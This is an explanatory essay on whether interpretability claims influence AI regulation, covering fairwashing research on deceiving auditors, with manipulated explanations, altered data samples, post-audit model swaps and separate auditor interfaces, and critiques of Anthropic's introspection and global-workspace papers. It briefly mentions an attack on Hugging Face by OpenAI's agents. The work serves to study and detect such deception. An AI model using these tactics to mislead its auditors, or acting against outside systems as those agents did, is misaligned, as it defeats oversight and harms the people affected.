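The firm is mostly responsible. Developers' publicity may have given it the idea that there had been "recent advancements", so Casper's request for more defensive writing is reasonable. But the firm named no source for its claim, had experts among its co-signers, and stood to benefit if officials believed it. It is harder to say whether anyone there knew the sentence was false when they wrote it. Carmack's explanation suggests that at least some of the signers were careless, as people often are with claims that support what they already want.

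### What the lawmakers made of it

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was not persuaded by Andreessen Horowitz on the black box problem. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee cited the firm several times, but on other subjects. It quoted the firm's warning that large AI businesses must not become a "government-protected cartel", and recommended that the government make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. On the black box, the committee followed other witnesses, writing that it is not always possible to trace how a model gets from an input to an output. It gave this as one reason for uncertainty about how soon models should be used in settings such as critical national infrastructure.

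The committee thought some improvement within three years was "highly likely" in five research areas, including interpretability, bias detection and error correction. Its sources for this included written evidence from Google and Google DeepMind. This is probably a small example of a developer raising legislators' confidence, although the footnote citing the evidence covers all five areas and doesn't specify what Google said about interpretability. The committee still asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naive.

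According to Wired-Gov, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in May 2024 that the black box was perhaps the most far-reaching challenge AI posed. It concluded that if people can't view a model's chain of reasoning, they must test its outputs more rigorously.

By this reasoning, a false claim about interpretability could do harm. A legislator who wants strict testing because models are opaque has less reason to want it once she believes they are not. Andreessen Horowitz offered that reassurance, but neither British committee accepted it. Individual senators' views after the December forum are unknown.

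The firm also relied on other arguments when opposing a specific bill. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, in September 2024. Lovely identified two false claims that dominated the firm's campaign against it. One was that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for certain dangerous purposes, when the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and later reasonable care. The other was that the bill's shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. Neither claim concerned interpretability, so the veto is poor evidence that interpretability claims had weakened a law.

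### Funded, accepted or required?

The US government's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 contradicts the firm's claim. In it, the Trump administration said that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood", and that people often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It considered this an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them robust, under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The plan supports public funding for interpretability but doesn't oblige any developer to use it. The administration also wanted the research partly to deploy AI more widely, which is a different aim from using it to hold models back.

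In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a legal duty to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. They can sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter gives examples of suitable evaluation methods, including adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Since these are only examples, a developer could presumably submit interpretability results as additional evidence about its model, but it could also comply without submitting any.

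California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Both laws let developers choose their own methods, which may include interpretability, but neither requires them to examine a model's internals.

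The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the scientific evidence for governments without recommending particular policies. An official could use it to decide how far to trust interpretability, but nothing in it gives a developer legal credit.

### Does publishing make any duty lighter?

None of these laws and codes exempts a developer from a test, report or audit in return for publishing interpretability research, so publishing it is not "regulatory positioning" in the sense of earning an exemption.

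In Europe, interpretability research could still help a developer argue that its model is acceptably safe. But good results from ordinary testing could help in the same way, and a regulator would have to judge whether the findings supported that conclusion. The advantage would come from the findings about that model, so a developer could gain it without publishing a paper or making a video.

In California, promoting interpretability might add to a developer's obligations. If a large developer writes in its framework that it will examine each new model's internals before release, SB 53 requires it to do so. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might therefore face a penalty if it said its tools could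 reliably rule out dangerous deception, knowing they couldn't. Most of the publicity is closer to calling the research "promising", which almost certainly would not lead to a penalty.

Positioning could still work more subtly. Officials who have read years of encouraging announcements may be more willing to settle for disclosure rules, under which a company like Anthropic could expect to look good. Evidence for this would be something like a legislator's speech, a staff memo or a negotiating record in which someone cites progress in interpretability as a reason for dropping a stricter rule. The British committees are evidence against it. Each knew that researchers were working on the problem or had heard that it was serious, and both wanted more testing.

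Interpretability is most closely tied to an existing legal duty in mortgage lending, where Amodei called the opacity of models "literally a legal blocker". Even there, a working method would only help a lender meet its duty to explain decisions, without making that duty less strict. A rejected applicant would still be entitled to the real reasons, and a plausible explanation that omitted them would not be enough.

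## How can an explanation make an unfair model look fair?

A rejected mortgage applicant can demand the real reasons, but she usually has to take the lender's word for them. If the model is too complicated to read, the lender may give her a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's decisions produced after training, often by building a simpler model that imitates it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company could choose an explanation that closely matches an unfair model yet makes it look much fairer. They defined fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair "while it might not be so". They also thought the law left room for it, because European data-protection rules call for explanations of some automated decisions without specifying what makes an explanation valid.

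### How two rules can agree with a model equally often and look different

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation agrees with the model. If $b(x)$ is the model's decision about a person $x$, $e(x)$ is the explanation's decision and $X$ is the set of people, then

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[e(x) = b(x)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates between two groups. A gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that properly affect the decision, but it is easy to calculate and Aïvodji and colleagues used it as their measure of unfairness.

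A hypothetical bank's model approves 30 of 50 men (60%) and 15 of 50 women (30%), a gap of 30 percentage points. When the women complain, the bank explains the model with a simple rule, perhaps one based on income and years in the same job. The rule approves 25 of the 30 men the model approved and no other men. It also approves the same 15 women, plus 5 more. The rule agrees with the model in 90 of 100 cases, but it approves 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a gap of only 10 points.

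Other rules could agree with the model just as often:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Fidelity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | | 30 points |
| The bank's rule | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 90% | 10 points |
| A rule that drops 5 approved men and 5 approved women | 25 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 90% | 30 points |
| A rule that adds 5 men and drops 5 approved women | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 90% | 50 points |

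Each disagreement changes the gap by at most 2 points, because each group has 50 people. With two groups of equal size, a rule with fidelity $F$ can therefore hide at most $2(1-F)$ of the gap, which is 20 points at 90% fidelity. To hide all 30 points, the bank would need a rule that disagreed with the model about 15 people. In practice the bank would usually hide less than the maximum, because a simple rule can't pick out exactly the people whose decisions the bank would like to change.

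Fidelity is an especially poor guide when approvals are rare. If a model approves five men and rejects the other 95 applicants, a rule that rejects everybody matches its decisions 95% of the time but shows no gap between men's and women's approval rates.

Anyone with a list of the model's decisions and each applicant's sex could count 30 men and 15 women, so the bank's rule wouldn't fool them. Fairwashing works on people who can't get that list, or who look at the explanation instead of the decisions.

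### The 2019 experiments

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the idea on two public datasets. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. On each dataset they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to stand in for the company's unfair model. They also set aside a "suing group" of people who had supposedly complained and demanded an explanation.

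The explanations were rule lists, which are if-then rules that a reader applies in order until one fits. To find them, the researchers wrote an algorithm called LaundryML, which searches for lists that make this quantity small:

$$(1-\beta)\,(\text{disagreement with the model}) + \beta\,(\text{gap}) + \lambda K$$

Here $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the list short. Raising $\beta$ makes the search put more weight on looking fair and less on matching the model. For each dataset, the researchers tried 12 settings and collected 50 rule lists from each. From the lists whose gap was at most half the model's, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

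On the income data, the model had a gap of 13 points between men and women. The chosen rule list agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and showed a gap of 5.8 points. On the Florida data, the model had a gap of 17 points between racial groups, while the chosen list agreed with it in 74.8% of cases and showed a gap of 8.0 points. The income result is more worrying because many people would accept an explanation that matched the model nine times in ten, whereas an auditor would have good reason to reject one that differed from it in a quarter of cases.

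The researchers then ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks how much each characteristic affects a model's decisions. On the income data, being male ranked second for the random forest and last for the rule list. On the Florida data, race fell from fifth place to thirteenth. An auditor who mistook the explanation for an accurate copy of the model and ran the tool on it would have concluded that sex and race hardly mattered.

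Fair-looking explanations were even easier to produce for single decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on 2,634 women whom the income model had predicted to be low earners, and whose neighbourhoods of similar people had a gap above 5 points. For every woman, it found a rule list that gave the model's answer and showed no gap in her neighbourhood. A rejected applicant would ask for this kind of explanation, but fidelity offers almost no protection here, because an explanation of a single decision has perfect fidelity if it matches the model on that decision.

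### How widely the risk holds

Two datasets and one kind of model aren't much to generalise from. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with four kinds of model and four datasets, adding a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and Taiwanese credit-card users' payment records. It also used four measures of fairness, three of which compare people who had the same actual outcome. This partly answers the objection that groups may differ for good reasons.

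Every combination of model and fairness measure tested had an explanation with less than half the model's unfairness. These explanations were logistic regressions, which give each of a person's characteristics a weight and add them up. Their fidelity was above 92% on the income data, 96% on the marketing data, 90% on the credit data and 81% on the Florida data.

The credit result is less alarming than it looks, because the models had gaps of only 2 or 3 points in the rate of positive predictions, and halving them conceals very little. The Florida models had gaps of 24 to 28 points, so a company would have had much more to hide, but its explanation would also have been wrong more often. Of the four, the income data again seem the best evidence of a practical danger, because the gaps were 16 or 17 points and the explanations had high fidelity.

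In the 2021 experiments, testing a tailored explanation on people the company hadn't seen mostly failed to expose it, because the explanations did about as well on new people as on the suing group. Checking whether an old explanation still fits after the company updates its model would often fail too. In one test on the income data, an explanation built for a neural network agreed with it in 95% of cases and with three other kinds of model in 93% to 95%. Some explanations did not carry over to other models, so this second check has some use, but an auditor who relied on it would miss many manipulated explanations.

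Aïvodji and colleagues suggested a better approach, which was to examine all the explanations above a certain fidelity instead of judging just one. If some of them show a large gap and others almost none, an auditor can infer little about fairness from fidelity, and she should not be reassured by whichever explanation the company picked. The range of gaps was wider on the income data than on the Florida data. In the invented example, an auditor who knew that rules with 90% fidelity could show a gap of anywhere from 10 to 50 points would give little weight to the bank's 10-point gap.

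Slack and colleagues, as well as Lakkaraju and Bastani, found in experiments that explanation tools and the people who use them could be misled.

### Choosing among true explanations

A company with several true explanations to choose from can pick one that hides the unfairness, so it doesn't need to build a flattering imitation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations that tell a person what would have changed the decision. In their fictional example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few things as possible, so by his own standard he should have given her the second one.

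*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a similar bank, which tells applicants to double their income when belonging to another demographic group would have been enough for approval. The people it refuses lose the chance to contest the decision because they don't know they have grounds to. The paper lists avoiding blame among the motives for choosing explanations this way.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one according to the provider's own ranking. But the provider can choose the ranking after looking at the candidates. In another of their loan examples, the explanation that changes the fewest features changes the applicant's gender. If the provider instead ranks explanations by the total size of the changes, one that leaves gender unchanged comes first. Both rankings are standard, and neither looks suspicious by itself.

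They then simulated an audit using the income data. The provider secretly avoided every explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status, and gave the auditor its code and a false account of how it ranked explanations. Ten cases were enough to show that something was wrong when the provider claimed to rank by the size of the changes, but when it claimed to rank by the number of changes, the first ten cases all matched that claim, and only 8 of the first 100 did not.

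Auditors usually get less help than that. The software searched for explanations partly at random, so its results depended on a starting number called a seed. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons, each averaged across 500 people, between explanations that could mention anything and explanations that avoided the sensitive characteristics. In 25 of them, the restricted explanations changed fewer things on average and so looked better by that measure. An auditor who didn't know the seed could not have told deliberate selection from luck. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance rather than trying to catch selection afterwards. The harder test that Casper wanted for Anthropic's features included the same precaution.

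### Catching a manipulated explanation

In 2022, *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, proposed detecting fairwashed imitations by comparing their errors across groups. Among applicants the model approved, the invented bank's rule approves 25 of the 30 men, or 83%, and all 15 women. Among those the model rejected, it approves none of the 20 men but 5 of the 35 women. Its errors therefore all either disadvantage men or favour women. An honest imitation would be expected to make roughly the same kinds of error in both groups. The detector combines the differences between the groups into one number and flags the imitation if that number passes a threshold.

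Setting the threshold is hard because honest imitations understate unfairness too. Suppose an imitation approves a share $T$ of the people the model approved and a share $F$ of the people it rejected, and that these shares are the same for men and women. If the model approves a share $p$ of a group, the imitation approves $Tp + F(1-p)$ of it. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives

$$\text{gap shown} = (T - F) \times \text{true gap}$$

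which is smaller than the true gap unless the imitation is perfect. With $T$ at 90% and $F$ at 10%, an explanation of the invented bank's model would approve 58% of men and 34% of women. Its fidelity is 90%, the same as the dishonest rule's, and it shows a gap of 24 points instead of 30. Nobody tried to hide the other 6.

To avoid accusing honest companies, an auditor has to tolerate some difference, which a dishonest company can exploit. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this on the Florida data with a model that had a gap of 21.4 points, assuming the company knew how the detector worked. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could find an explanation that showed no gap without triggering the detector. With the threshold at 0.1, the smallest gap it could show undetected was 10.7 points. They describe the detector as robust against an informed adversary, which seems reasonable if the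 threshold is low enough, but at 0.1 the company could still hide half the gap.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes AXE, which scores the quality of an explanation without needing to know the correct one. In a replication of one known attack, AXE always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but a company trying to deceive an auditor would presumably look for an attack that AXE had not already been shown to detect.

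### Deceiving the auditor without an explanation

A company can also give the auditor an altered sample of its data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tested whether statistical tests can detect this. The tests easily caught methods that changed people's individual characteristics, but on three datasets they missed subtler methods. Larger samples made the alterations easier to detect. On one dataset, a company could alter a sample of 10% of the data without being detected, but not a sample of 20%.

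Or the company can pass an honest audit and then change the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much damage this could do if the company had to keep only the decisions the auditor had checked. Let $N$ be the number of decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, $B$ the number the auditor can check, and $s$ the size of the larger group. In the worst case, the company can increase the gap by at least

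$$\frac{N-B}{s}$$

The invented bank could widen its gap by approving the 20 rejected men and rejecting the 15 approved women, so $N$ is 35. If all 20 people the auditor checks are among those 35, the bank can still change its decisions on the other 15 after it passes. That would add 15/50, or 30 points, and double the gap to 60 points. This assumes that the bank can produce any pattern of decisions. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found less manipulation than the worst case, and bigger audits reduced it but did not eliminate it.

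A company can show the auditor a different model from the one customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) argues that an auditor can't detect this if she relies only on an interface the company built for her, however many questions she asks. In the paper's simulation, women received favourable decisions at 24% of the rate for men, below the 80% standard. The company could appear to comply by changing about a third of the women's unfavourable decisions to favourable ones on the auditor's interface.

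Their remedy is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the website its customers use. The auditor compares the two and counts contradictions. The match needn't be perfect. In their test, the auditor guessed people's gender from their first names with 94.2% accuracy, and still had a 70% chance of catching the company when she used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons. With about 340, she was practically certain to catch it. But the company must not supply the figures she uses to judge how many contradictions are normal, since it could then explain away the ones it caused.

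How much an auditor gains from looking inside a model depends on what she wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained thousands of small classifiers and gave simulated auditors different amounts of access to them. Internal access did little to help them measure a gap in a model's decisions, because an auditor can estimate it by collecting more decisions. It helped much more with detecting when a developer had answered one question with the model's response to another. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to about 0.69, which still leaves many mistakes.

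### Has a company been caught?

The dishonest companies in all these experiments are imaginary. The researchers trained the unfair models themselves, mostly on public data, and played both the company and the auditor. They proved that fairwashing is possible and sometimes easy, but their results can't show how often it happens.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, who have revised their paper since 2023, say the danger "is not theoretical". They cite researchers who found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public site during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. These are the closest this literature comes to documented cases of fairwashing, but neither involves a company explaining an unfair model with a fairer-looking one. A faulty interface would also produce discrepancies, so proving fairwashing would take evidence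 that the company meant to mislead.

The small number of proven cases is only weak reassurance, because a company that disguised an unfair model well would leave outsiders with a plausible explanation and no reason to investigate. Internal emails or a former employee would be more likely than a statistical test to expose the deception.

### Which conditions hold for frontier developers?

Fairwashing requires an explainer who has an interest in the result, can choose among explanations and controls access to the model. Frontier developers have such an interest, since some explanations of a model's misbehaviour are much better for business than others. This interest doesn't make the explanation they prefer false, since a bank with a fair model would also want people to think it fair.

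Developers can also choose among explanations, at least by deciding which experiments to run and which results to publish. Unlike Bob, they can decline to give an explanation, because nobody has sued them for one. It is harder to say how much their methods let them vary the explanation itself, because a feature or a circuit is a different kind of thing from a rule list.

Google DeepMind gives up control of access to its open Gemma models, but Anthropic keeps it for Claude and OpenAI keeps it for its main models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI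 have promised could considerably reduce the companies' control if they are free to run their own experiments.

So a frontier developer is in roughly the position of the invented bank, but the percentages from these experiments don't apply to interpretability research. LaundryML builds a separate model that only has to give the same answers, without using any information about how the original reaches them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the model itself and can test a claim by steering the model, which should make it harder to pass off an explanation that has nothing to do with it.

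On the other hand, fairness is unusually easy to check, because an outsider who distrusts the bank's rule can count how many men and women got loans. Outsiders have no comparably simple way to check a developer's account of why its model misbehaved.

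## How much room do language-model methods leave for a favourable story?

Before publishing a claim about a model's recorded activity, interpretability researchers choose which behaviour to study, which features to show, what to name them, what to compare them with, and which failures to report. These choices can make a result look better than it is even when nobody means to deceive, unlike in the fairwashing experiments, where an imaginary bank looked for a flattering explanation.

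### From activity to claim

Researchers usually start with behaviours on which their method has a good chance of working, and readers may take the results as typical. In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate tasks that need flexible thinking from tasks a model does automatically. They acknowledged choosing tasks where the distinction was clear. It is unclear for many tasks of practical interest, and they could not predict which kind a new task would be.

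Researchers choosing which features to show may find different ones each time they run the method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting numbers between training runs. In one case, with about 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30%. The others aren't necessarily meaningless, but a set of striking features from a single run can't be a complete inventory of the model's concepts.

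Labels cause more trouble, as Casper's complaint about interpretability illusions suggested. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports one in BERT, an early Google language model, where a neuron seemed to stand for different concepts in different collections of text.

An invented example shows how a label can look perfect and still be poor. A feature fires on 1,000 passages, of which 400 are about the concept in its label. The concept occurs in 2,000 passages overall. Precision is the share of firings that fit the label, and recall is the share of the concept's passages that the feature catches:

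$$\text{precision} = \frac{400}{1000} = 40\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{400}{2000} = 20\%$$

The 20 passages on which the feature fires most strongly are all about the concept. If the researcher prints them, every example is genuine, but a random 20 of the 1,000 passages on which it fires would have included only about eight that fit. She could also choose a vaguer label. If the new label fits 900 of the 1,000 passages but applies to 30,000 passages overall, precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 3%. For a safety monitor, low recall is the more dangerous problem. If the concept is deception, the feature does not fire on 1,600 of the 2,000 deceptive passages.

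The choice of comparison can change what a good score means. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated grader rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network responds differently to different words, and an autoencoder can pick up those differences. A high interpretability score alone therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, and steering is better evidence.

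Unreported attempts are the hardest for outsiders to check. Suppose a method works 10% of the time at every setting, and a researcher tries 20 settings with 50 trials each. On average, the best setting will appear to work more than 18% of the time by luck. She can avoid this error by using one group of examples to choose the setting and another to measure how well it works.

### Can Claude notice an implanted thought?

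Anthropic announced its introspection study on 29 October 2025 under the title *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), tested whether Claude could report on its own activations. Asking Claude isn't enough, because it was trained on many people's descriptions of their thoughts and can imitate them. So Lindsey changed the activations and checked whether the answers changed too.

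For example, he recorded the model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. The difference was a direction for something like "all caps". He told the model that he might inject a thought, added this direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer.

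Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the right layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and lucky guessing can't explain the 20%. However, the 20% applies only to that layer and strength, and it would be somewhat inflated if he chose them using the same trials.

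Lindsey was open about much of this. He called his opening examples "intentionally cherry-picked" and explained that he chose the concepts and strengths but not the model's responses. He warned that the ability was highly unreliable and that the model might have made up everything in its answers except noticing and naming the injection. For instance, nothing in the experiment confirmed Claude's statement that an injected thought felt overly intense.

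Lindsey also set four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state, the model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output, and the model must internally represent that it is in that state. He said he did not directly demonstrate the last condition, which is also the closest to what most people mean by awareness, so the title somewhat overstates what the experiments established.

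A reader commenting on the forum post *emergent introspective awareness in large language models* objected that Lindsey had confused introspection with detecting a signal from outside. That seems fair for the injection test, since a person who notices an electric shock isn't introspecting in any interesting sense. The objection applies less well to another test, in which Lindsey forced the model to begin an answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread". The model afterwards described the word as an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it described the word as intended. The model seems to have been using a record of what it had been about to write.

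Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found moderate detection and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check. They concluded that post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to act as an assistant, largely brings out the ability. Lindsey had told the news site Transformer that it "emerged without training" (*Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*). He presumably meant that nobody had trained Claude for this task, but readers could easily have thought he meant that the assistant training played no part.

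### The global workspace paper

Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes in the human brain work separately and unconsciously, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all of these processes can read. On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found something similar in Claude. Its announcement, *A global workspace in language models*, begins with the thoughts a reader can describe and control, which it says scientists sometimes call "consciously accessible".

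Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it was about to say them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the model's activations affects what it says now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's list at the same or a later token, they computed

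$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The top scores make a list of words that the activations tend to make the model say. Averaging matters because it removes effects peculiar to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such word directions the J-space.

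Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

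In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the same swap would work for many different questions, as it should if the model's other processes all read from one workspace. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers didn't know whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or their tool failed to find them.

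The strongest evidence that the J-space is special comes from splitting a concept's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variance. But when the model had to name an item it had thought of, swapping the inside part put the new item among its top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part.

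Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it say that the passage was in French and give "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language experiment used only eight passages.

The J-lens also gives researchers many chances to find an interesting word, because it produces a new list of words at every layer and token. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, they searched for "damn" among the top five words at every copied token, across more than half of the model's layers. A ten-token sentence read at 14 layers would give the word 700 places to appear. The comparisons make luck a much less likely explanation here. "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials with the assistant model and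 30% with the model before its assistant training, and it never appeared when they told either model to think about the concept.

The meaning of "damn" is less clear. In their introduction, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that it surfaces when the model "fails to suppress a thought". In the detailed account, they said they had not shown that the failure caused the word, and that the instruction itself might have caused it. The model almost always failed to suppress the thought, so they had few successes for comparison. Someone who read only the introduction would get the more charming interpretation.

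### Hoel's objections

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, criticized the paper in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, in a post titled *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. His main objection is to the method, the J-lens, which measures how much the model's activations dispose it to say something. Hoel calls this reportability. He thinks most of the other findings follow from it, because anything a model can report will probably be used in its reasoning, and information that strongly affects the output will naturally be used by later layers. He offered duller descriptions of the J-space, such as an inner monologue or a gradual conversion of internal processing into output.

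Hoel also objected to the vocabulary. The original global workspace theory describes separate modules and signals that loop back through the brain, and a language model has neither when it computes a token. He said Anthropic had dropped most of the theory's requirements and kept those associated with reportability. Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged these differences and taken no position on whether Claude has experiences. But a title containing "global workspace" suggests consciousness to anyone who knows the theory.

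Hoel's complaints about publication resemble Casper's from 2024. He thought neither this paper nor the introspection study would ever be peer-reviewed. He complained that this paper came with beautiful figures and a huge social media campaign, and was too long for a critic to answer in full quickly. He admitted that he hadn't dealt with every experiment. He also said that, with proper controls, explanations other than introspection fitted the earlier study's data better.

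He also suspected a commercial benefit. He expected that being coy about whether AI is conscious would attract talented staff and encourage customers to form one-sided attachments to chatbots. He allowed that the people making such claims may believe them, so his argument is mostly about the claims' effects. He gave no evidence that the paper had helped Anthropic recruit staff or gain customers.

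His objection to the method is strongest for the experiments on verbal report, because Gurnee and colleagues agreed that the way they built the lens should lead them to expect some connection between it and what the model says. The objection is weaker for silent reasoning. The model could have worked out the number of legs using activations that had little to do with saying "spider", so the finding that it mostly didn't is informative. The Spanish passage also counts against the idea that the J-space is simply where processing turns into output, because changing the J-space left some output unchanged. However, all of these findings can be described without calling the J-space a "workspace".

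### The invited commentaries

Anthropic invited experts to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). This differs from peer review because Anthropic chose the commentators and none of them could reject the paper. But their criticisms are signed and public, unlike many referees' reports.

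Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, were the most enthusiastic, calling the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They have a stake in the theory's success, and Dehaene disclosed that Claude had helped him with a first draft. They still asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way something enters human awareness. Anthropic then added a test in which the model read ambiguous prompts. Early layers represented the ambiguity, while later layers settled on one meaning. Dehaene and Naccache took this as support for a limited workspace. Hoel gave a more ordinary explanation, that the model had committed to one interpretation, which any reader of an ambiguous sentence eventually has to do.

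Four researchers, three of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguished three claims that readers might run together:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They thought the evidence for this was strong.
- These representations form a single connected stream. They saw signs of this but weren't convinced.
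- The stream works like the workspace in the original theory, connecting specialised modules. They pointed out that the paper hadn't shown that such modules exist.

They didn't object to Anthropic's use of "global workspace", but their first claim would have made a more accurate title. They also partly anticipated Hoel, noting that a tool designed to find directions with large effects will tend to find directions that seem widely influential. They disagreed that the central result was trivial, because nobody could have been sure that words a model was ready to say would also be used in its silent reasoning. They remained very uncertain whether Claude has experiences.

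Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the J-lens gives useful though imperfect access to it. He declined to judge the comparison with the brain, which he found the least interesting of the paper's claims. He expected the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour but worse at confirming them, and to produce many false positives. Because he works for a competitor, his praise is harder to dismiss as promotion.

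### Trying it on other models

Nanda and two students also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using an advance draft. He reported that the core claims had held up, but the individual results were uneven:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate words in other languages | Replicated |
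| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Poor scores, but Nanda counted it as a success |
| Facts that take two steps to work out | Ambiguous, because swapping the answer itself worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The failures matter because Nanda had named poetry and arithmetic among the results he found compelling in Anthropic's paper. He suggested that they failed because his team had made mistakes or because Qwen was less capable. Either is plausible, but the lens might also work less well on other models. He counted the association test as a success because relevant words ranked well above others, and because his test allowed only one correct answer when several were reasonable. These were judgement calls, and he made them in the method's favour even though he works at a rival company.

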